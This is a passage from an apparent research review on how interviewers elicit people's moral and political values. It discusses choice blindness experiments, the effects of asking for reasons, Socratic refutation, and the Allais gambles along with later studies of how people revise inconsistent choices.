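The same caution applies to the effect of giving reasons. When Strandberg and colleagues combined the two experiments, accepted answers had shifted by about 20 points after a few minutes if participants only read them aloud, and by about 30 if they also explained them. A week later, the shifts were about 10 and 20 points. Participants may have talked themselves into the new position, but those who gave explanations also corrected more of the alterations (53% against 44% in the first experiment, and 56% against 46% in the second), so the ones they accepted may have involved weaker opinions to begin with. Across all altered answers, explaining added only about 3 points to the shift in each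 experiment, which could be chance.

Other details of the explanations are also hard to reconcile with simple self-persuasion. Participants who accepted an alteration did not change their minds more when they talked for longer, but those who corrected one did move slightly further toward the false answer when they took longer. The researchers noticed that some of them had started to defend the false answer before they backtracked.

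False feedback can also change what people choose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, repeated the card trick with 40 participants and then showed them the same pairs of faces again. Participants repeated their original choice 93% of the time when the experimenter had given them the face they chose, but only 57% of the time when the experimenter had swapped it, and 44% of the time when they had not detected the swap. This design avoids the problem that Chen and Risen found in the free-choice experiments, because the experimenter, not the participants' taste, determined which face participants believed they had chosen.

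Spending longer looking at a face is unlikely to be the only reason participants came to like it. To test this, the researchers openly gave another group the rejected face to look at for ten seconds. This group chose their original face again 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had been tricked in the same experiment. The difference only just reached the usual standard of significance, and each group had only 20 people, so familiarity may have contributed something.

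### Working out one's own opinion from the record

Johansson and colleagues explain their results with *self-perception theory*, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s. According to Bem, people often work out their own attitudes the way they work out other people's, by looking at what they have said and done. Someone who sees a friend order fish every week concludes that the friend likes fish. Similarly, the woman who believes she rated the statement about doctors at 2 concludes that she must have doubts about telling patients everything. She takes that conclusion into account when she next rates the statement.

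On this theory, people's later answers depend on what they believe they said, whether or not they said it. That would explain why the answers participants corrected hardly changed later. It also fits the experiment with imaginary vacation choices, in which people came to prefer destinations they only thought they had chosen.

This is reasonable, since surveys seldom change by themselves and most people have at some point ticked the wrong box or forgotten what they wrote. A participant who remembers one answer and sees another has two pieces of evidence about her opinion. If she gives them equal weight, her next answer should fall halfway between them. Strandberg and colleagues point out that, a few minutes later, participants had on average shifted about half the distance.

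Cognitive dissonance could also produce these changes. A participant might move toward the false answer because disagreeing with herself bothers her. Johansson and colleagues thought this unlikely because of their group's early data on pupils, which widen with surprise or mental effort. Participants who missed a swap showed no such widening. But a 2023 study by the same group found wider pupils on swaps that participants had not reported. So the pupil data no longer support self-perception over dissonance, although under both theories the false record changed people's answers.

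### Were the original opinions real?

Someone who will defend either side of a question may have no opinion on it. Hall and colleagues considered using choice blindness as a test, counting an attitude as real only if the person notices when it is reversed. They were reluctant to do so because it would mean that half of Sweden had no views on the country's most prominent moral controversies. That result would be awkward for pollsters, but it is possible. Converse concluded something similar about Americans and economic policy.

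A stronger reason to reject the test is that people's answers were fairly stable when left alone. In the 2018 experiments, between 83% and 88% of unaltered answers were on the same side of the midpoint a week later. If participants had been answering at random, about half would have been. Still, this does not prove that they had settled opinions before the survey, because someone who makes up an answer and remembers it a week later will give it again. If self-perception theory is right, some of the stability comes from the same process that made the false answers last.

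In the second of those experiments, participants had rated their confidence higher, on average, for answers they went on to correct (77 out of 100) than for those where they accepted the alteration (58). People who did better on three short reasoning puzzles also made more corrections.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in an online survey conducted in Argentina before the 2015 presidential election. About 2,500 people completed the version with altered answers, and they let 55% of the alterations stand. (They also asked to change about 7% of the answers that nobody had altered.) The detection rate was more than 40 percentage points higher for the strongest opinions than for the weakest. Government supporters were better at noticing changes to their answers about welfare and the distribution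 of wealth, while opposition supporters were better at noticing changes to their answers about corruption, and these were the issues that mattered most to each side. This pattern suggests that the answers had real opinions behind them.

An interviewer will learn more by asking how sure someone is of a particular answer than by asking whether they have strong opinions in general. Participants in the park who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at detecting reversals than anyone else, and self-rated political involvement made no difference in the 2018 experiments.

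Three studies tested whether false answers on specific issues would also change a broader judgment. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues surveyed voters during Sweden's 2010 election campaign on twelve issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly swapped in a set of answers that favored the other side, changing about seven per person. Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they discussed. The experimenter then added up the score with them, and 92% accepted a total that put them on the other side. When they marked their voting intention again, it had moved an average of 16 points out of 100 toward that side, compared with 2 points in a control group.

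The researchers concluded that 48% of these voters were willing to consider switching coalitions, but that figure includes 12% who were undecided both before and after the experiment. Only 10% went from firmly supporting one side to firmly supporting the other. The researchers asked about voting intentions immediately after the trick, so nobody knows how many changes lasted until election day.

The other two studies found no such movement. Rieznik and colleagues also tried the trick face to face with 56 people in Buenos Aires, and none of those who had a preferred candidate switched. In the online version, 5% of people with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of people with unaltered answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

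A few weeks before the 2016 election, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked 122 people in New York to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on twelve traits, such as courage and experience (*Depolarizing American voters*, 2020). For 69 of them, the researchers moved many of the answers toward the middle. These participants corrected only 12% of the alterations they discussed, and 94% of them justified a total score that labeled them "open-minded". One, who had strongly favored Trump, explained that he didn't really stand for either candidate. But when these participants rated how competent each candidate would be as a leader, their ratings of the two were as far apart as the control group's.

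The American and Argentine results fit Fischhoff's view that people have a few settled commitments and work out answers to narrower questions when they need them. A voter may have known for years which party she supports without ever deciding what she thinks about gasoline taxes. If someone misreports her answer on the tax, she may accept it and still vote as she always has. In Sweden, the twelve issues came directly from the two coalitions' platforms, so people may have found the total a better guide to how they ought to vote. In Argentina, both of the historically dominant parties had left-wing and right-wing factions, and some participants who kept their candidate said the questions had missed what mattered in their politics.

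### Noticing a mistake without mentioning it

All these studies rely on participants to speak up when something is wrong. Grassi and colleagues suspected that many people notice and say nothing, which they call *covert detection*. They asked 41 people to choose between pairs of color photographs, and on eight of the thirty trials the computer showed the photograph that the participant had rejected. Participants mentioned 56% of these swaps at the time. Afterward, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all thirty. Participants identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned and rarely picked an unswapped pair.

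Some participants thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the program had a bug. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them later said they had assumed it was part of the procedure. One had reacted to the first two swaps with obvious surprise and then explained the choice anyway. Participants' pupils widened when a swapped picture appeared, by about as much whether or not the participant objected.

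Grassi and colleagues then tried black-and-white photographs of faces with 23 other people, who later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. They may have missed more swaps at the time or found it harder to remember thirty pairs of similar faces. Either way, the amount of covert detection depends on the material. Eight swaps in thirty trials also give people more chances to become suspicious than two reversed answers on a clipboard do.

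It is unclear how much of this carries over to moral and political surveys. In the park, the researchers asked increasingly pointed questions before revealing the trick, and counted even a vague suspicion as detection. The 2018 results are harder to explain by politeness, because a participant who knew the tablet was wrong and kept quiet to avoid a fuss would have had little reason to give the same wrong answer on a new form a week later.

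Grassi and colleagues suggest that such people changed their minds when they saw the altered answer and later forgot some of what they had originally thought. If so, they were less blind than the Lund researchers believed. But the problem is much the same for anyone trying to find out what people value, because seeing the altered answer still changed what they said.

People are also more willing to object when they have reason to doubt the researcher. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues had 77 students choose between faces on a computer, which showed them the wrong face three times. For two of the three groups, a fake Windows error interrupted the experiment after the first swap, and an actor playing the researcher came in to fix it. He was self-assured with one group and admitted to the other that he didn't really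 know how to deal with the problem. On the next swap, 44% of the students who had met the incompetent researcher clicked "I chose the other card", compared with 11% of those who had met the competent one and 13% of those who had seen no error message.

By the third swap, the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Marchant and colleagues got a similar short-lived effect when the actor posed as another participant and criticized the laboratory in the waiting room, and a smaller one when 442 people read different welcome messages online. They think people start out assuming that researchers don't make mistakes, and so blame themselves when something looks wrong. Patients may well make the same assumption about a doctor who reads their wishes back to them from a chart.

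### Confirming the answer before challenging it

Choice blindness experiments do not show how easily people give in to arguments. In an open challenge, the woman knows that her answer was 6 and that the objection about the frightened old man came from the interviewer. She can tell him he is wrong, suspect his motives or hold to her answer more firmly. In a choice blindness experiment, the interviewer misreports her answer, so she has nobody to resist. She thinks she is explaining her own view, and any arguments she gives are her own.

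Older experiments on role-playing fall between these two situations. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King asked people to argue for assigned predictions, such as how many movie theaters would still be open in three years. People who made the arguments themselves moved toward the assigned position more than people who did not, even though everyone knew it had been assigned. So arguing for a position can influence people even when they have no false belief about their own opinion. The shifts in the choice blindness experiments combine the effects of arguing and of a false belief, so they are not a sound basis for predicting what an honest argument would do.

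The choice blindness experiments show that interviewers should make sure they have an answer right before they question it, and especially before they ask for reasons. Reading the answer back and asking "Is that correct?" is not enough. In the 2018 experiments, half the participants went through a similar check, in which they read the statement aloud and said where their mark was and whether this meant that they agreed. They still missed 56% of the alterations to their answers in the first experiment and 54% in the second.

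It would be safer to have the woman answer again before she sees or hears what the interviewer wrote down. If she says 6 and his notes say 2, they can sort out the discrepancy before either of them starts defending a position. Some discrepancies will be changes of answer rather than clerical errors, since 11% to 13% of the unaltered answers in those experiments crossed the midpoint within minutes. Those changes are useful to know about, because someone who wavers before the challenge may well do so afterward.

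The interviewer should also repeat the original statement word for word. If he summarizes a participant's view as "honesty matters more than comfort", she may accept the summary and start defending a principle she never endorsed. A chatbot that paraphrases an answer before questioning it can cause the same problem. Telling people that mistakes happen and making corrections easy should help, but a warning alone may not do much. Marchant and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which telling eyewitnesses that errors might occur did not significantly increase the share who noticed that someone had changed their identification.

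Anyone who later judges the interview needs both the original answer and the interviewer's version of it. Otherwise, a transcript in which the woman calmly explains her 2 would look like good evidence that she had meant it.

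## Asking people to give their reasons

Once the interviewer has confirmed that the woman's rating is 6, the mildest challenge he can offer is "Why do you think that?" The question contains no counterargument and doesn't reveal his view. It can still change her answer, even outside experiments where someone has secretly swapped the answer she is explaining.

### Values that people have never had to defend

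In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied *cultural truisms*, beliefs that nearly everyone holds and rarely questions, such as that you should brush your teeth every day. As the psychologist Gregory Maio recounts in Opinion Science's *Values with Greg Maio*, people agreed strongly with these statements but often couldn't say why, and a paragraph or two of counterarguments could reverse their opinions.

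In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) proposed that values such as equality are truisms too. In their first experiment, participants' ratings of certain values changed after they listed their reasons for considering those values important or unimportant. In the second, ratings changed only among participants who had not received supporting arguments beforehand. The second experiment is more informative because ordinary wavering can't explain the difference between participants who received arguments and those who didn't.

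Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, report that the ratings went up. In their own summary, Maio and Olson say only that the ratings changed, and their hypothesis doesn't require a particular direction. Someone who has never thought about why equality matters could come up with better reasons than she expected, or worse ones.

These people may still have had real values. Maio and Olson think a value gets its importance from strong feelings and from memories of having acted on it, according to Frost's (2006) thesis on how people use values. Children also learn values without arguments, since adults teach values such as honesty as absolutes. The woman may care a great deal about candor and remember times when she lost something by being candid, yet have no argument for it. If her rating changes when she looks for one, that shows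 only that the rating wasn't based on arguments.

Maio and Olson included a version of the prediction check in their third experiment. Some participants were high self-monitors, meaning they tend to adjust their behavior to suit the social situation. Their ratings predicted their related attitudes less well after they analyzed their reasons than before. Other participants' ratings did not become less predictive. Self-monitoring was one of several traits the researchers examined, so this difference could be a chance finding, but it makes sense that people who care how they come across would look for reasons that sound good.

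### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had already found something similar with jam. In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), they had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked from very good to very bad for *Consumer Reports*. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the others wrote about something unrelated. Everyone then rated the jams. The ratings of students who had not analyzed their reasons correlated with the experts' rankings at 0.55 on average, compared with only 0.11 for those who had.

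Expert taste is an odd standard for what a student wants, since a student may like jam that experts rate poorly. A 1993 poster study by Wilson, Schooler and others used a better standard, the participants' own later satisfaction. Students chose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or a humorous picture with a caption. Of those who simply chose, 5% took a humorous one, compared with 36% of those who had first written about their reasons. When the researchers called a few weeks later, the students who had analyzed their reasons were less happy with their posters.

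Wilson argues that people often don't know why they like something. When asked, they give reasons that come to mind easily, sound plausible and are easy to put into words. For example, it is easier to say what is funny about a captioned cat than what is beautiful about a Monet. People then treat these reasons as evidence of how they feel and adjust their opinion to match, as self-perception theory would predict. The adjustment wears off, and they are left with a poster they didn't much like to begin with.

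*Deliberation decreases the likelihood of expressing dominant responses* draws a narrower conclusion from the poster study. A poster only has to please its owner, so an immediate feeling is a good basis for choosing one, and deliberation can only weaken that feeling. Many other decisions depend on facts that a first feeling doesn't reflect. Both of Wilson's studies were small by current standards, so their effect sizes are uncertain.

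The woman's question about dying patients shares features with both kinds of decision. She can easily say that people have a right to the truth, but it is much harder for her to explain what made her uneasy about a relative's last weeks. If the interviewer asks why she said 6, she may give the easy reason, find it convincing, and move to 7 without learning anything about what she wants.

### Giving reasons for moral judgments

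Experiments on moral dilemmas suggest that asking people for reasons makes them more sensitive to moral norms. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) asked people whether the actions described in 48 short stories were acceptable. They told some participants to go with their gut reactions and others to think of reasons that would justify their answers. The second group knew that they would have to explain themselves at the end.

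The stories consisted of twelve scenarios in four versions each. A moral norm either prohibited the action or called for it, and the action did either more good than harm or more harm than good. From the pattern of answers, the researchers estimated three probabilities. An answer follows the consequences with probability *C*. If it doesn't, it follows the norm with probability *N*. If it follows neither, the person favors doing nothing with probability *I*. The chance that someone accepts an action that breaks a norm but does more good than harm is therefore:

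C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Thinking about reasons raised *N* in all three experiments: from 0.40 to 0.49 among 165 people online, from 0.56 to 0.62 among 249 students, and from 0.61 to 0.67 in a British sample. It had no consistent effect on *C* or *I*. With the British estimates, the formula gives a 40% chance of accepting such an action for people who relied on their gut and 35% for people who thought about reasons. That is a modest difference, about half a story in twelve.

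The British experiment also included a group who paused to think about their gut reactions. Their *N* was 0.59, about the same as for people who just answered, and all three groups spent about the same time on the task. The difference therefore came from searching for reasons rather than from extra thought in general.

People may have realized that norms mattered more to them than their first reactions suggested. Or they may have chosen the answer that was easiest to defend, since they expected to give a reason and "you can't kill an innocent person" is about the easiest one anyone could give. The second explanation also fits Slovic's highway programs, where people seemed to choose what they could most easily defend. But the easy reason there was about consequences ("it saves more lives"), and here it is about norms. An explanation that fits both results after the fact is weak unless someone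 measures beforehand which reasons people find easy to give.

Timing may also matter. Ng and colleagues asked for reasons before people answered. They cite work by Stanley and others in which people decided first, then evaluated reasons for and against their decision, and rarely changed it. This seems to conflict with Maio and Olson's results, but a rating can move a point or two without the person changing sides, and Stanley's participants judged reasons the researchers supplied. People may also feel more committed to a verdict on a particular case than to a rating of how much they value equality.

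### Asking how instead of why

An interviewer who worries about prompting convenient reasons could instead ask how a policy would work. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman asked Americans for their positions on policies such as a national flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Participants then explained, step by step, how the policy would work. Afterward they rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. People who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. In a further experiment, people with strong positions who had explained how the policy worked were less willing to donate a small bonus to a group on their side than those who had listed reasons.

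The idea was that people can always find reasons in their general values or in things they have heard, so listing reasons never shows them how little they know. Trying to explain how a policy works does show them, and those who discover that they don't understand it become less sure of their position. If so, asking how a policy works would be a challenge that removes false confidence without suggesting an answer.

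The moderation did not replicate. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications of the second and third experiments, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again reported understanding the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were no more moderate, and they favored their own side as much as before.

These results are less disappointing for someone eliciting values than for someone hoping to reduce polarization. The woman might discover that she has no idea how doctors estimate how long a patient has to live, and still think patients should hear the estimate. A "how" question seems a fairly safe way to check whether a person understands what she is rating, because it can expose a gap in her knowledge without changing her answer much. But it can't show whether the answer reflects what she wants.

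### Giving reasons for the other side

Interviewers sometimes ask people for reasons against their own view, as in "What would someone who disagreed with you say?" Dissonance researchers have studied a stronger version of this request since the 1950s. They have participants write an essay for a position they oppose and then measure their attitudes. According to the standard theory, people who feel they chose to write the essay can't blame anyone else for the contradiction, so they reduce their discomfort by shifting their attitudes toward what they wrote. People who were told to write it have an excuse, so their attitudes should shift less.

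That prediction failed in the largest test so far, *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. It was based on a 1983 experiment with ten people per group, which had reported a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. Nearly all the laboratories told students that their university was considering a large increase in tuition fees. One group had to write arguments for the increase, a second wrote them after being told that the choice was completely theirs, and a third suggested other topics for the university to look into. Most of the students had rated the proposal a week or more earlier, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

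| Task | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support afterward (1–9) | Change in support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for the increase, by choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Arguments for the increase, on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Other topics, by choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

The first column shows that students who had a choice knew they had one, but it made almost no difference to how much their attitudes changed (1.00 compared with 0.97). Writing the arguments did make a difference, as students who argued for the increase by choice moved 0.53 points further (about 0.3 standard deviations) than those who wrote about something else.

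Support also rose by 0.47 points among students who had not argued for the increase. Regression to the mean probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers didn't select students for low first ratings. These students had read that a committee was considering the increase, which may have made it seem more reasonable, and they gave their second rating in a laboratory, whereas most had given the first online. Without this group, a researcher would have credited the arguments with nearly twice their actual effect.

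It is less clear why writing the arguments changed people's minds. The students may have persuaded themselves, or, according to dissonance theory, discomfort may have driven them toward what they wrote. Those who argued for the increase did report more discomfort and conflict than the others, as the theory predicts. But among those who did so by choice, the most uncomfortable ended up the least favorable to the increase. This doesn't refute the theory, because the students who hated the idea most may have been both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to persuade. Vaidis and colleagues don't think their experiment can show which explanation is right.

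The result means that an interviewer who tells the woman she needn't answer is being polite but won't protect her rating. If she argues for sparing patients the truth, her rating may drop a little, whether she volunteered or was told to. Five minutes of writing was enough to cause this effect in the students, but they gave their second rating as soon as they finished, so nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

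### When giving reasons helps

So far, giving reasons looks mostly like a source of distortion, but it can also help people act on values they already hold. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001), some participants thought about their reasons regarding equality, while others only rated how important it was. In what seemed to be a separate study, participants then divided points between their own team and another, with substantial incentives to favor their own. Those who had considered their reasons divided the points more equally.

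*Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) reports that this was not because the reasons had made equality more important to people or brought it to mind more easily. People who mentioned concrete cases among their reasons, such as affirmative action at work, treated the teams more equally than people who did not. People already held the value, and the examples seem to have helped them recognize a situation where it applied. This explanation is close to Fischhoff's view of basic values.

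The choice of example matters, though. In the 2009 experiments, some participants thought about equality using the example of discrimination against women in the workplace, and others using discrimination against left-handed people. Almost everyone in a similar group of students considered both unacceptable, but participants who had thought about women went on to divide points between the teams more equally. Reading about the example was enough to produce this difference. It is therefore better to ask the woman for a case of her own than to offer her the frightened old man, since the case she has in mind can affect how she applies the value next.

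Giving reasons for a value also makes it harder to argue away. Maio wrote a two-page attack on equality, expecting people to hold on to the value even if they couldn't defend it. As he recalls in the Opinion Science interview, their ratings moved by something like 30% to 50%. *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003) found that such an attack was less persuasive if participants had first worked out arguments for equality or rebutted arguments against it. An interviewer who asks for reasons before raising an objection may therefore get a different answer from one who raises the objection first. The woman who has just explained why candor matters will probably be harder to move with the story of the old man. That could be because she now understands her own view better, or because she has spent five minutes preparing to defend it.

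Reasons can help the interviewer even when they don't help the person giving them. If the woman says that doctors shouldn't lie when a patient asks a direct question, she has understood "always tell dying patients the truth" more narrowly than he meant it. He can then reword the statement and ask her to rate the new version.

### Recording both ratings

An interviewer should record the rating before asking for reasons, and treat any later rating as a new measurement instead of a correction. If he asks for reasons first and records only one rating, nobody can tell how asking for reasons affected it. If he replaces the 6 with the rating she gives after explaining herself, he is assuming that giving reasons improves answers, which was false for the posters and probably for Maio and Olson's high self-monitors.

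He also shouldn't assume that the reasons changed her answer, since moral ratings waver anyway. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that ratings of more general moral statements, taken from two standard questionnaires, were about as unstable as ratings of sacrificial dilemmas. Ratings of the woman's statement about doctors probably waver too.

With enough participants, a researcher can ask a random half to explain their first ratings, which separates the effect of giving reasons from changes people would have made anyway. Another group could think about the question privately, as some people did without help in a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment on AI dialogue. Including this group would show whether putting reasons into words for someone else makes a difference.

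With only one person, the best the interviewer can do is keep both ratings and ask again a few weeks later without asking why. If she has gone back to 6, giving reasons probably had only a passing effect, as it seems to have had on the students who took home a cat poster. If she hasn't, which rating to use depends partly on its purpose. A member of a hospital ethics committee has to defend her position to other people, so there is a strong case for using the rating she can give reasons for. A patient deciding what she wants to hear from her own doctor doesn't have to justify her preference to anyone, so her first answer shouldn't count for less because she couldn't explain it.

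## Pointing out contradictions: Socratic questioning

Once the woman has given a reason for her 6, the interviewer can compare it with her other beliefs. Suppose she says that doctors should always tell dying patients the truth because patients have a right to run their own lives. He asks whether that includes deciding what they want to hear, and she says it does. He then brings up the old man who begged his doctor not to tell him. If patients decide what they hear, this doctor should keep quiet, which contradicts her claim that doctors should always tell the truth. The interviewer has shown her the conflict without giving his own opinion.

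Socrates questions people like this in Plato's dialogues. Scholars call the method the *elenchus*, a Greek word that the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates (469–399 BC)* (1998) translates as "putting to the test" or "refutation". It goes roughly like this:

1. Someone states a claim that he believes.
2. The questioner gets him to agree to further claims, which often seem too obvious to dispute.
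3. The questioner shows that these further claims imply that the original claim is false.
4. The person has to give something up. In the dialogues it is usually the original claim, but a fair interviewer would ask which one.

### How Socrates refutes Polus

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a young rhetorician named Polus says that suffering injustice is worse than committing it. Socrates believes the opposite, and gets Polus to agree to three more claims:

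- Committing injustice is more shameful than suffering it.
- If one thing is more shameful than another, it must be more painful, more harmful, or both.
- Committing injustice is not more painful than suffering it.

It follows that committing injustice is more harmful, and so worse, than suffering it. Polus abandons his original claim that suffering injustice is worse.

Polus could have denied that injustice is shameful. Another character, Callicles, complains soon afterward that Polus called it shameful only because he was embarrassed to say what he really thought. Polus could also have asked who suffers the harm. A robbery may be shameful because it harms the victim, even if the robber benefits greatly.

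If Polus really found injustice shameful, Socrates uncovered a commitment that Polus had never thought through. If Callicles is right, the conflict was between what Polus believed and what he was willing to say in front of an audience, and his new answer was further from his real view than his old one. The argument is the same either way, so we can't tell from a transcript which happened.

### Which claim has to go

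As Potter points out in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, Socrates derives the contradiction from the original claim together with further claims. He can therefore prove only that the claims are inconsistent as a set. At least one of them is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which.

The woman could resolve the contradiction by dropping "always" from her statement about doctors. She could also decide that patients have no right to refuse bad news, or that running one's own life requires knowing the facts. The interviewer's questions make dropping "always" the natural choice, because he began with her statement about doctors and treated everything else as evidence against it.

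Another interviewer might first ask her to rate "Patients should decide what their doctors tell them", and she might give that a 6 as well. He then asks whether it is wrong to deceive someone who trusts you, whether a doctor who lets a dying man expect to recover is deceiving him, and whether doctors may do wrong to spare someone's feelings. If she answers yes, yes and no, she will probably lower her rating for letting patients decide. She could hold the same beliefs in both interviews and still reach opposite conclusions. A developer who has a chatbot question people this way also has to decide which statement it asks about first.

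Economists face the same difficulty with preferences. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, imagine someone who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. No ranking fits all three choices, but changing any one of them makes them consistent. Changing the first gives the ranking y, z, x; changing the second gives z, x, y; and changing the third gives x, y, z. Each change puts a different option first. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that an economist who wants to correct this person's preferences has to find a mistake in how the person formed one of them, not just show that they are inconsistent.

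### Why Socrates thought he had found the truth

The classicist Gregory Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus". In 1983 he asked how Socrates could claim to have proved a thesis false when he had shown only that it conflicted with premises nobody had argued for. His answer was that Socrates made two assumptions:

- Anyone who has a false moral belief also has true beliefs that imply its opposite.
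- Socrates's own moral beliefs are consistent with each other.

Socrates based both assumptions on his experience. He had always managed to refute people who disagreed with him from premises they accepted, and in years of argument nobody had caught him in a contradiction. If both assumptions hold, all his moral beliefs must be true, because a false one would contradict other, true beliefs he held, and his beliefs would then be inconsistent.

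The weak point is the assumption that everyone already has the true beliefs needed to refute their false ones. Socrates's victories show that he was good at finding premises people would accept, but not that those premises were true. *The Problem of the Socratic Elenchus* (2003) treats this gap between acceptance and truth as the central issue. A clever opponent with different morals might have won just as often. Socrates never lost an argument, but this is also weak evidence that his beliefs were consistent, since he usually asked the questions.

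The philosopher Donald Davidson took the assumption seriously. Inspired by Vlastos, he wrote in *Plato's Philosopher*, an essay in the London Review of Books, that Plato himself returned to the idea of reaching truth through consistency. Davidson argued elsewhere that most of a person's beliefs must be true for anyone to understand her. If so, removing contradictions should usually remove errors, though this doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular belief is true. *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), a survey, describes other scholars' doubts that Socrates had a single method.

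Someone eliciting values can make a weaker assumption than that the woman has the moral truth inside her. They need only assume that, before the interview, one of her conflicting commitments already mattered more to her than the other. This is the discovery view, and it may be true of only some conflicts.

### The Allais choices

Researchers have mostly studied contradictions using gambles, because they can say exactly which choices conflict. The best-known example comes from a lunch in Paris in May 1952, when the French economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical gambles to the American statistician Leonard Savage. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

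| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 because it makes them rich for certain. They also choose Gamble 4 over Gamble 3, since a 10% chance of winning is almost as good as 11% and the prize is five times bigger. But the second pair is the first pair without an 89% chance of $1 million, as Weber explains in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*. Savage's *sure-thing principle* says that people should ignore any outcome that is the same whichever gamble they choose. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same within each pair, so they should make no difference. On the other tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3 and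 Gamble 2 to Gamble 4, so someone who prefers 1 to 2 should also prefer 3 to 4.

The conflict also shows up in the algebra of expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice. Let *u*(1) and *u*(5) be the values a person places on $1 million and $5 million, and let winning nothing be worth zero. Choosing Gamble 1 over Gamble 2 means that

*u*(1) > 0.10 × *u*(5) + 0.89 × *u*(1), so 0.11 × *u*(1) > 0.10 × *u*(5).

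Choosing Gamble 4 over Gamble 3 means that 0.10 × *u*(5) > 0.11 × *u*(1). No values can satisfy both.

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, which violated his own theory. He later thought the problem through in terms of numbered tickets, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though he admitted that his original choices still attracted him. Switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 would have made him equally consistent. Allais thought he should have given up the principle instead, because a cautious person can reasonably accept lower expected winnings in return for certainty, but choose the higher expected winnings when neither gamble is certain.

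In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would react as Savage did. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind. Those who made the Allais choices then read a defense of Savage's principle, and those who followed the principle read a defense of Allais. When all 29 chose again, most made the Allais choices. In a second experiment, a different group rated both arguments before choosing. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then mostly chose in line with Savage's. Slovic and Tversky had no good explanation for this.

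Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the first experiment with 147 people and real money. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 31 switched to the Allais choices after reading Allais's. The total number of people violating the principle therefore barely changed, from 60 before the arguments to 59 after.

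Allais's argument probably did change minds. Of the 87 people, 31 switched to the Allais choices and only 2 switched to the opposite violation (Gambles 2 and 3), although the two had been roughly equally common at the start. Some of the 31 would have switched anyway, because people don't always make the same choice between gambles when asked again, but that inconsistency should also have led more people to the opposite violation. A researcher who had presented only Savage's argument might have concluded that people accept the principle once they understand it, and one who had presented only Allais's might have concluded that they reject it.

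### Revising the rule or the choice

In the Osnabrück experiment, participants read economists' arguments. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) instead wanted people to face only their own contradictions, and left open which side they should revise. They studied six standard rules of rational choice, including transitivity and independence, a close relative of Savage's principle.

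First, 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram with colored circles in place of lotteries. They decided whether to let the rule make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Finally, whenever a participant's choices broke a rule she had selected, a screen showed her the rule and the choices together. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone. Any of these decisions could determine her payment.

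Participants selected the rules about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, then you prefer C to A". Participants selected these only about 10% of the time. The table shows what participants did about the conflicts.

| Response to the conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
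|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left both as they were | 37% | 33% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would undo once she understood the rule and what it implied for her choices. People had more information when they revised than when they first chose, so the researchers treat the revised answers as closer to what people wanted. On that reading, the 47% were mistaken choices and the 13% were mistaken endorsements of a rule. The researchers do not claim that every violation is a mistake.

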